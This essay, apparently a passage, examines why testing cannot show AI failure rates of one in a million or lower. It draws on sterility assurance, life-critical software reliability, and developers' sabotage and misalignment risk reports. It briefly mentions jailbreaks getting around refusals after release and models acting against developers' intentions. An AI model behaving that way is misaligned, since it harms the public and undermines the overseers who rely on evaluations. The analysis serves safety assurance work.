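# Justifying ultra-low failure rates for AI when sampling cannot reach them

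## Why testing alone cannot establish a very low failure rate

Developers of AI systems sometimes need to claim that a system almost never does something disastrous, which may mean once in a million uses or once in a billion. Running the system a few thousand times and counting the failures cannot establish such a rate, because the count will usually be zero whether the true rate is one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred billion. Manufacturers of injectable drugs and surgical implants face the same difficulty when they claim that at most one item in a million carries a living microorganism after sterilization. Inspecting finished items could not confirm that figure, so they derive it by measuring how well the sterilization process kills microorganisms.

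A developer has to define what counts as catastrophic behaviour. For a chatbot that knows a good deal of chemistry, it could be an answer that gives the user working instructions for making a chemical weapon. The unit of use is one query, though for an agent that works alone for hours it might be a task or an hour. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one query from the chatbot's real traffic produces such an answer. Exposure, N, is the number of queries over the period the claim covers, perhaps a year. The expected number of failures is N × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. If N × p equals 1, that chance is about 63 percent.

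The result of this multiplication depends heavily on how failure is defined, so a failure rate means little without its definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure rate in the same way, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers in which the model failed to refuse, and the broadest also includes gibberish.

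Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) can fail in all of several thousand trials and still work at least once in the first million attempts after release.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record surprising, so the tester can rule out every p that would make it too surprising. With the usual cut-off of 5 percent, the largest p that survives is the solution of

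(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and said it works for n above 30. A surgeon with 100 patients and no disasters can rule out only disaster rates above about 3 percent.

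The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate is above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/n. Finding that probability would require a Bayesian calculation with a prior. The bound rises to about 4.6/n at 99 percent confidence, and a single observed failure raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/n.

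*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public suites of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A clean run on the largest suite reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, lowers the bound to one in 701. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 73 percent chance of completing the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT suite without a failure. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to test for a failure rate of one in a hundred, but all eight are far too small to establish the much lower rates needed when a failure would be catastrophic.

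How far a test sample falls short depends on the traffic. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, roughly 29,000 a second, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Even that count is high enough to make the sample too small, and it is probably well out of date. The service had over 700 million weekly users then, and by July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). People also send more messages as they get used to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found users sending 50 percent more a day six months after signing up.

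| Target failure rate | Clean tests needed (95 percent) | Time ChatGPT users took to send that many messages in mid-2025 | Expected failures a day at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | a tenth of a second | 2.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | under two minutes | 2,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 29 hours | 2.5 |

Most of those messages have nothing to do with chemistry. If a developer counted only the ones that do, the failure rate per message would be higher, but there would be proportionally fewer messages, so the expected number of failures would stay the same.

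A large developer can afford to run three million automated queries. It might also be able to afford three billion, but even if none failed, they would support only a claim of no more than about two or three chemical-weapon recipes a day. To claim that a whole period of use will probably pass without any failure, the developer needs the number of uses times the failure rate, N × p, to be small, say 0.05. Since n tests without a failure show only that p is below 3/n, this requires n = 60 × N, or sixty tests for every use. Tests of agents also take longer. Three million one-hour tasks would take about 340 years of running time, not counting the time needed to review the results.

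### The sterility test

Drug manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Pharmacopoeias, the official books of standards for medicines, prescribe a sterility test in which a laboratory takes a few units from a lot and checks whether microbes grow from them in a culture medium. In its 2004 guidance on aseptic processing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered a lot of 10,000 units of which 0.1 percent, or ten units, are contaminated. Any of those ten could infect a patient, yet a test of 20 units passes the lot 98 percent of the time, since 0.999²⁰ is 0.98. The test is dependable only when contamination is widespread. If a tenth of all units are contaminated, it detects the problem about nine times in ten.

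If 20 units pass a sterility test, we can be 95 percent confident that the contamination rate is below about 14 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million clean units, but the lot has only ten thousand, and the test destroys every unit it examines. The FDA wrote in the Federal Register in 2011 that nobody can demonstrate the absolute sterility of a lot without destroying every article in it. American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* (2026) describes the sterility test as a test for "safe enough".

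Manufacturers still run the test because a positive result is informative. A test this insensitive would hardly ever find a contaminated unit in a good lot, so the FDA wants any positive result investigated thoroughly. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a model's true failure rate is one in a million, a run of 2,000 tests has a 0.2 percent chance of producing a failure. One failure in such a run is therefore strong evidence against a claimed rate of one in a million, but a run with no failures barely supports the claim.

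### Life-critical software

The classic argument in computing that testing alone cannot establish a very low failure rate is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center. The paper concerns programs that fly aircraft or control reactors, which were typically required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli called a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability".

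A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If a laboratory ran one copy until it failed, the expected wait would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years. A single failure also gives a poor estimate. To distinguish a mean life of 10¹⁰ hours from one of 10⁹ with reasonable error rates, the laboratory needs about three failures, which would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that laboratories could seldom afford to test more than ten.

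Butler and Finelli then considered ways around this problem. One was the reliability growth model, in which testers fix each bug they find, record how long the next one takes to appear, and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier NASA experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence at these rates takes the same infeasible amount of testing. They concluded that industry must either accept a more modest requirement or give up on establishing the rate by experiment, though they liked neither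 option.

Whether a result about flight computers applies to a language model, which a developer can copy onto thousands of machines, depends on how much faster testing runs than use. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception. If a system receives only one input a day in service and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years; at one input a month, it is 16 days. Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, likewise argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. An AI system that someone consults once a day could qualify for the exception, but a chatbot answering 29,000 messages a second is far from qualifying.

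Safety engineers have had the same exchange about driverless cars. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor quoted a calculation that a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would take about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed. Someone replied that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take only 14 years. That is correct, but those cars would be in service, so the public would carry the risk while the evidence was being collected. This risk may be tolerable for familiar kinds of crash, but the approach doesn't help with a failure that must not happen even once.

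### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The bound of 3/n holds only if the tests are independent, they come from the same distribution as real use, and the judge of the answers recognises every failure.

Near-copies of a prompt add little information because their results are not independent. If prompts come in clusters of m that pass or fail together, n tests count as only n/m independent tests, and the bound rises to 3m/n. Repeating the same prompt can still reveal failures, because language models choose their words partly at random and can refuse a request many times and then comply. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put each prompt to a model 100 times at each setting and found failures even with conservative settings. The estimated failure rate started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats, so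 a suite that runs each prompt once will miss some failures. But repeats cannot replace new prompts. The stress-testing study quoted earlier for its definitions of failure collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. If only a particular kind of request triggers a fault, the effective sample is closer to 90, and a clean record would bound the rate at one in 30, not one in 3,000. An agent's steps within one run depend on each other, so the tester has to count whole runs. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a clean record then bounds the risk of a longer campaign only when combined with an additional model of the losses from failures.

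The distribution matters because a clean record covers only the inputs that the testers drew. A suite of harmful requests is a harder test than ordinary traffic, but a much easier one than a determined attacker who keeps varying a prompt until something works. A new model version or a new tool also changes the system under test, so strictly speaking the count starts again. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues that for drones and vessels too, any statistical bound holds only if the test set-up resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right. Steered sampling, which seeks out likely failures and then corrects for having done so, needs fewer tests but depends on the same conditions.

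Even when test inputs come from the right distribution, testing can keep revealing new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the common case in which testers do find failures and want to know how likely the next input is to reveal a new kind. Its method computes a valid upper bound on that probability from the results as they arrive. But nobody can set a useful bound before testing starts without assuming something about the inputs, because the failures might be spread over so many rare kinds that the total probability of the unseen ones barely falls, however long testing lasts. A developer therefore cannot promise in advance that a given number of tests, such as ten thousand, will be enough.

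The bound also depends on how well the judge recognises failures. If it recognises only a fraction s of them, a clean record of n tests bounds s × p, so the bound on the failure rate p is 3/(s × n). A judge that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the bound. If the judge cannot recognise one kind of failure, such as a synthesis route disguised as a cooking recipe, the tests give no bound on that kind. Butler and Finelli noted that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The FDA asks laboratories to prove that their sterility test does not give false negatives, by checking that it recovers microbes added deliberately. A judge can also raise false alarms. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will produce 3,000 alarms in three million tests, and people must read all of them before the record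 can be called clean.

### The process argument

Sterile manufacturers justify a failure rate of one in a million by measuring how well their process kills organisms. *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, defines the sterility of a lot as a probability and accepts only validated processes as grounds for it, "not by reliance solely on sterility testing". The manufacturer measures how many organisms the items carry beforehand and how quickly the process kills very resistant ones, then calculates how many should survive a full cycle. Such a process argument infers a failure rate from measurements of the process, without counting failures in the finished product. For AI, the process might be safety training or a filter, and developers would measure the factor by which it lowers the failure rate where failures are still common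 enough to count. Each measurement is feasible, but the argument then extrapolates to failure rates too low to measure. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at ultra-low ones, where no experiment can check it. A process argument therefore needs a reason, beyond the fitted curve, to think that the process stays equally effective once failures become too rare to observe.

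## Stating the claim and choosing the target rate

An assessor can check a claim about a failure rate only if the developer has specified the event, the unit of use, the population of uses, the period, the rate and the confidence level. For the chatbot that knows chemistry, the claim might read: "We have 95 percent confidence that, during 2027, a query from the public to this model version, with its filters on, has at most a one in 100 million chance of producing an answer that a panel of chemists would accept as working instructions for a listed chemical weapon."

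The panel and the list resolve disputes about what counts as a failure. Naming the public as the population excludes the developer's own staff, who may use the model without filters and would need a separate claim. The period fixes the exposure and gives the claim an expiry date, which it needs because users keep inventing new jailbreaks. The confidence describes the evidence, so more testing can raise it without changing the model's failure rate.

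### How vague wording hides a change of unit

Suppose the developer writes instead that the model gives out weapon instructions "less than one time in a million". This could mean one in a million messages, users, or requests for such instructions. The per-message claim is much weaker than the per-user claim. ChatGPT's mid-2025 figures imply about 1,300 messages a year for each weekly user, so a rate of one in a million per message is about one in 770 per user per year. The per-request claim is far stronger than either.

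The same mistake is easy to make with sterile goods. A sterility assurance level (SAL) of one in a million is the chance that a single item is contaminated, so a batch of 10,000 items that just meets it has about a 1 in 100 chance of containing at least one contaminated item.

A change of unit is also easy to miss when harm is measured in money. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how much harm AI could add to cybercrime and compare it with the $1 billion of damage that California's AI safety law, SB-53, uses in its definition of a catastrophic risk. As they acknowledge, their estimate is a yearly total over many attacks, while the law's figure refers to a single incident. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand ransomware attacks costing $1 million each, or from a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The ransomware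 attacks would not meet the law's definition, because each causes far less than $1 billion of damage.

### From tolerable harm to a target rate

The developer, or a regulator, has to start from how much harm is tolerable. Say that they accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of one catastrophe a year, and that people use the system 10 billion times a year. Treat every failure as a catastrophe for now. The chance of at least one failure is close to N × p when that product is small, so

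p = 0.001 / 10,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹³,

or one in 10 trillion per use. Failures may come in clusters, for instance when users share a jailbreak that works, but clustering cannot push the chance of at least one failure above N × p, so the division errs on the safe side.

By the rule of three, showing this rate by testing would take 30 trillion tests without a failure, which is 33 years of ChatGPT traffic at its mid-2025 level. Ten billion uses is only four days of that traffic, and covering a full year would lower the target to roughly one in a quadrillion.

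If the developer can say which uses could cause a catastrophe, the target applies only to those, and it becomes looser in proportion:

| Share of uses that could cause the harm | Number of such uses a year | Target rate per such use | Clean tests needed (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
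| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |

The three million tests in the bottom row are feasible, but every row still requires 3,000 tests for each dangerous use expected in the year, and the tests now have to imitate those uses, not ordinary chat. The share of uses that are dangerous is also an estimate. If the developer puts it at 1 in 10 million when it is really 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk is a hundred times higher than the claim implies.

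A failure leads to catastrophe only if someone follows the recipe and succeeds. Anterola and colleagues use the standard decomposition, in which expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success. If only one recipe in a thousand would ever lead to deaths, the tolerable rate of recipes is a thousand times higher than if every recipe did. This adjustment is legitimate, but a developer could use it to justify almost any failure rate by guessing a low enough probability of harm after a failure. An assessor should therefore ask for separate figures for the rate of bad answers and the probability that a bad answer leads to harm.

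### Targets in other industries

A figure like 1 in 1,000 a year might come from the risk criteria used in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two official ones. US aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor puts the highest yearly risk that industry routinely accepts from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. Having a target is no evidence that anyone has met it. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission,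 but the actual record of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels and measures them on two scales. For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. Level 1 means a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 4 means one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For a system that works continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The two scales roughly agree for a system needed once a year, because the per-hour figures are ten thousand times smaller and a year has about ten thousand hours.

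| Field | What must not happen | Unit | Highest accepted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA crewed flight | Loss of the crew | Mission | 1 in 270 |
| UK nuclear power | A death (limit of the unacceptable) | Plant-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sterile products | A living microorganism on the item | Item | 1 in a million |
| IEC 61508, level 4, continuous use | A dangerous failure | Hour | 1 in 100 million |
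| Aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Flight hour | 1 in a billion |
| The chatbot above | A catastrophe | Use | 1 in 10 trillion |

The chatbot's target allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, ten times the nuclear limit for a death, even though its per-use figure is ten million times stricter than the target for sterile products. Lowering the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to 1 in a million would require a target of 10⁻¹⁶ per use. The events also differ in severity, since a contaminated syringe endangers one patient and often does no harm, whereas a chemical attack could kill hundreds.

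### Why sterile means one in a million

The one-in-a-million figure for sterile items is a convention that was not derived from infection rates. In *The limits of sterility assurance*, von Woedtke and Kramer call it neither evidence-based nor measurable, and say it creates a probably unique situation in which the law requires a condition that no one can show has been met. Laboratory methods can track how many spores survive down to about one survivor per hundred test objects (10⁻²). The remaining four orders of magnitude, down to 10⁻⁶, are extrapolated.

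They propose tiers instead. Heat-tolerant injectable drugs would keep 10⁻⁶, which they find reasonable for water-based preparations because surviving microbes can multiply in storage. Heat-tolerant medical devices would need 10⁻⁴. Heat-sensitive reusable devices would need 10⁻³, provided that validated cleaning beforehand removes more than 4 logs. Products that cannot meet even this requirement would need proof of killing at the lowest level that experiments can reach, and would be labeled "microbiologically safe for the designated use".

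They argue largely from what happens before and after sterilization. Cleaning and disinfecting a reusable instrument already removes at least 7 logs. The instrument then lies unwrapped throughout the operation, collecting microbes from the air and the surgical team, so the last few logs of sterilization may make little difference to the patient. It usually takes around 100,000 bacteria per gram of tissue to start a wound infection, although a hundred staphylococci can be enough where there are stitches. Insisting on 10⁻⁶ everywhere also raises costs and keeps out gentler methods. They particularly doubt the extrapolation for these methods because of their kill curves.

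Their weakest argument is that, in practice, nobody could detect a difference in infection rates between products at 10⁻⁶ and products at 10⁻³. That is probably true, but it does not show that the difference is harmless, because the few infections from contaminated products would be lost among infections from other causes. Out of 100 million items, 100 would be contaminated at 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 at 10⁻³. The two researchers had also been developing low-temperature methods, which would benefit from a looser tier.

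Official standards have moved some way in this direction. The European standard EN 556-1 allows a manufacturer to label a device sterile if the theoretical probability of a living microorganism on it is at most 10⁻⁶, but a note lets regulators accept a higher probability in individual cases. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* (Lambert, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) explains that industry concentrated on the requirement and neglected the note, partly because the standard gave no method for justifying an exception. A 2017 technical specification, ISO/TS 19930, supplied a risk assessment for single-use products that cannot withstand a process strong enough for 10⁻⁶. This assessment can lead to an SAL of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴.

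Before then, manufacturers of delicate products usually used aseptic processing, which means sterilizing the parts separately and assembling them in very clean conditions. Regulators prefer sterilization in the sealed package, because it kills whatever got in during assembly. Lambert and colleagues argue that a sealed product sterilized to 10⁻⁴ can be safer than an aseptic one. If they are right, strict adherence to 10⁻⁶ had been pushing some manufacturers towards the riskier method. Lambert and colleagues work for device makers and a consultancy, which have an interest in flexible rules, but their argument is consistent with von Woedtke and Kramer, who give 10⁻³ as the contamination probability usually assumed for aseptic production.

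An AI developer could make the same mistake. If a regulator demanded an impossibly low failure rate from models with a filter but none from models without one, developers would have a reason to drop the filter.

### What AI developers claim

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen developers committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the resulting thresholds are largely qualitative. For example, "meaningful uplift", meaning real help towards a biological weapon, addresses the right concern but doesn't specify how much help is too much. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, also without a figure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers mostly use a model's capabilities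 as a proxy for risk. Many also consider only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but they disagree on which baseline to use.

Anterola and colleagues compared three developers' policies on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model adds "expected harm at severe scale", and OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. The researchers also tried to convert such language into dollars. Under their central assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting the effective exposure of a model able to carry out a full network intrusion to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. They chose many of the inputs by judgement and call the result illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for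 biological weapons.

Besides the $1 billion figure, SB-53's definition of a catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Both numbers describe the event without specifying how improbable it has to be.

Anthropic's recent assessments of its own models show how vague a rate is when it is given in words instead of numbers. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes the phrase to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague. Anthropic used the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It rated the risk from Claude Mythos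 Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April and the risk from Claude Opus 5 very low in July.

In August the rating rose to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's separate arguments still added up to a very low risk, and it chose the higher rating out of caution. The rating therefore reflects both the estimated risk and Anthropic's confidence in that estimate. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic now expects more harm or is just less sure of its earlier estimate. Nor can the reader tell whether the two ratings differ by a factor of two or a hundred.

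Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the new rating appeared, defines the risk from each kind of misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developers' intentions) as the probability that it exists, times the harm it would then cause, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report gives its conclusions in words, calling severe misalignment that is widespread but unknown "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from unknown widespread misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean a 1 percent probability and safeguards that fail to prevent 30 percent of the harm, the product is 0.3 percent. If they mean 5 percent and 50 percent, which fits the words equally well, the product is 2.5 percent, about eight times as much. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone would measure its terms.

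Outside reviewers have to use the same terms. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

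### Whether numbers help

The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards, and thinks the public is entitled to one. Refinery risk assessors seldom have exact probabilities either, so they sort risks into bands a factor of ten wide, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 a year. That is precise enough to rank the risks and see what a safety measure achieves. If Anthropic had used such bands, readers could have seen how far its rating moved in August.

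The objection to stating a numerical rate is that nobody has the data to support one, so a number would give a false impression of knowledge. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main obstacle is an incomplete list of possible catastrophes, since people can assign a probability only to an event that someone has thought of. It still recommends numerical estimates, with one group writing detailed scenarios and a separate group estimating their likelihood and damage as an insurer would.

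Existing forecasts partly support the objection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts experts' 2 percent estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with a 25 percent estimate for human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Extinction is the narrower event and should have a lower probability, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between the two figures. But the disagreement is visible only because both sides gave figures, and they would have seemed to agree if both had said "a real risk".

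False precision is a serious danger when a developer presents a number as a finding. It is less of a danger when the number is a target, because a target can be useful even if nobody can verify it directly. Nobody can prove that the sterile industry meets its 10⁻⁶ target, but the target determines how long the steriliser runs, and an inspector can check the running time. A target for AI could be useful in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards gives working instructions in response to one in ten queries that ask for them, and the target for such queries is one in 100 million. The safeguards together must then lower the rate ten-millionfold, or by 7 logs, and the developer has to show how much of that reduction each safeguard provides.

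## How sterilization validation infers one failure in a million

Manufacturers of sterile goods routinely claim that a process reduces the number of microbes by 12 logs, although no test can measure a reduction that large. They support the claim with validation, most of which they do before selling anything. A manufacturer has to count microbes, measure how fast resistant spores die, and find the place in the load that is hardest to sterilize. Later, it has to check that every cycle repeats the conditions it tested.

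### Counting the microbes

The starting count is the bioburden. In *Determination of the Sterilization Dose of Gamma-Ray Irradiation*, Susanto, Komara and colleagues (2023) measured it for a collagen membrane meant for gum surgery. They took ten membranes from each of three batches, shook each one in sterile water, mixed the water with a nutrient jelly and counted the colonies that grew over four or five days. Twenty-nine membranes had between 1 and 12 colonies, and one had 30. The average was 6.6.

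Washing does not remove every microbe, so a laboratory also has to measure what share its method recovers. A sample of 30, like the sterility test, can easily miss rare, badly contaminated items. If one membrane in a thousand carried a million microbes, the sample would probably include no such membrane, but the true average would be about 1,000 microbes per membrane instead of 6.6, and about 150 times as many would survive sterilization. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sterilization of Health Care Products* (2019), which reproduces the international guidance ISO 14161, notes that bioburden varies with raw materials, process control and the seasons. Manufacturers who rely on a low count may therefore have to keep measuring it.

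### The hardest place and the challenge organisms

Heat, gas and radiation do not reach every part of a load equally well. Lambert and colleagues mention narrow tubes that gas penetrates slowly, parts that heat slowly, and dense parts that block radiation. The manufacturer has to find the position in the chamber and the spot within the product that are hardest to sterilize, and the claim has to hold there. If a test strip won't fit in that spot, the manufacturer can use a stand-in, such as a long coiled tube with spores in a capsule at one end.

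The spores come on a biological indicator, often a strip of paper or metal carrying about a million of them. Spores are the dormant form of certain bacteria and are much harder to kill than growing cells. Manufacturers use *Geobacillus stearothermophilus* to test steam and *Bacillus atrophaeus* to test ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilizes products too delicate for heat. After the cycle, a laboratory puts the strip in a growth medium, usually for a week, and checks whether anything grows.

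The label on an indicator gives the number of spores and their D-value, but both are approximate. The Bureau of Indian Standards accepts a count between half and three times the labelled number. The D-value holds only under the conditions in which the supplier measured it. It changes with the material the spores sit on, and spores deep inside a load tend to be harder to kill than the label suggests.

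### The kill curve

The usual model assumes that the same share of the living organisms dies in each minute. *Ozone as a Next-Generation Sterilization Process in Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine* (2026) writes this as dN/dt = −kN, where N is the number still alive and k is a constant. The solution is exponential decay, which microbiologists express with the D-value:

expected survivors = N₀ × 10^(−t/D),

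where N₀ is the starting number, t is the exposure time and D equals 2.303/k. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for survivors, the curve is a straight line.

If an item carries a million spores with a D-value of 1 minute, one spore should be left after 6 minutes. After 12 minutes, the formula gives 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶ expected survivors, or about one survivor among a million such items. Expected survivors convert into a chance of at least one survivor in the same way as expected failures convert into a chance of at least one failure. The chance is 63 percent at 6 minutes and almost exactly one in a million at 12 minutes, which is the SAL.

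"Overkill" steam sterilization relies on the same calculation. In Pharmaceutical Technology's *Understanding Overkill Sterilization* (2007), the consultant James Agalloco explains that 12 minutes at 121 °C would reduce the chance of a surviving spore to 10⁻⁶ even if an item carried a million spores with a D-value of 1 minute. Real items carry far fewer microbes, and most of those are much easier to kill.

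A laboratory can measure D by stopping the process at several times and counting the survivors. In a worked example from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the count starts at 2.5 million, falls to 31,000 after 4 minutes and reaches 190 after 8. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the counts gives a D-value of 1.9 minutes. Counting works down to about 50 survivors.

The laboratory also has to check that the line is straight, but the official check is loose, requiring an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of only 0.8 or more. A process might achieve a 2-log reduction in the first minute, 1 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. Its curve clearly bends, yet a straight line would fit it with an R² of 0.88. The fitted D-value would be 1.1 minutes, although the real one would have risen to 3.3 by the fourth minute. *Using nitric oxide (NO) for gas sterilization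 at room temperature* (2026) still applied this threshold to three species of indicator spore before calculating how long each would take to reach 10⁻⁶.

### The half-cycle method

A manufacturer can also avoid measuring D by using the half-cycle method, which involves finding an exposure time after which no indicator grows, then at least doubling it for routine use. Device makers who sterilize with ethylene oxide have tended to prefer this method because it is easy to understand, according to *Use of Overkill Half-Cycle Qualification Data to Support Reduction of Exposure Time*. The ethylene oxide standard, as quoted in *Ethylene Oxide TechTip* from the contract sterilizer STERIS, requires two more runs at the shorter time, also without growth. It also requires a very short run that leaves survivors, to show that the laboratory can grow spores damaged by the gas. Without that check, a lack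 of growth caused by a faulty growth medium could be mistaken for successful sterilization.

Suppose the manufacturer puts ten indicators with a million spores each through the half cycle and none shows growth. By the rule of three, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that the expected number of surviving spores is at most 3 across all ten indicators, or 0.30 per indicator.

Going from a million to 0.30 is a reduction of 6.5 logs. Doubling the time gives 13 logs and leaves about 9 × 10⁻⁸ survivors per indicator, well below one in a million. But this holds only if the kill curve stays straight, so that the second half kills as efficiently as the first. The ten strips provide no evidence about that, because nothing on them survived the first half.

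People in the industry often infer a larger reduction from the same results. Cosmed Group, another contract sterilization company, takes ten indicators without growth as proof of at least 7 logs, and so 14 for the full cycle. It reasons that at most one indicator in ten could have had a survivor. But even with an average of 0.2 survivors per indicator, or 6.7 logs, all ten would be clean 14 percent of the time. The Pharmaceutical Technology article pools 60 indicators from three runs and arrives at about 9 logs, where the rule of three gives 7.3. Doubling the exposure doubles this gap from 1.7 logs to 3.4, a factor of about 2,500.

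Pooling indicators is also valid only if they all went through the same conditions. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that ten indicators spread around a load are not replicates, because some places are harder to sterilize than others. Ten clean strips then show only that the expected survivors on all ten add up to no more than 3. In the worst case, all 3 are on the strip in the coldest corner, and the reduction there is only 5.5 logs. Doubling would give 11 logs there and leave 9 × 10⁻⁶ survivors, nine times the target. If the manufacturer puts a strip in that corner in each of the three runs that the ethylene oxide standard requires, and none of those strips shows growth, the bound there improves to one survivor per run, or 6 logs. Doubling then gives 12 logs and leaves 10⁻⁶ survivors, which just meets the target of one in a million.

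### Why partial kills are more informative

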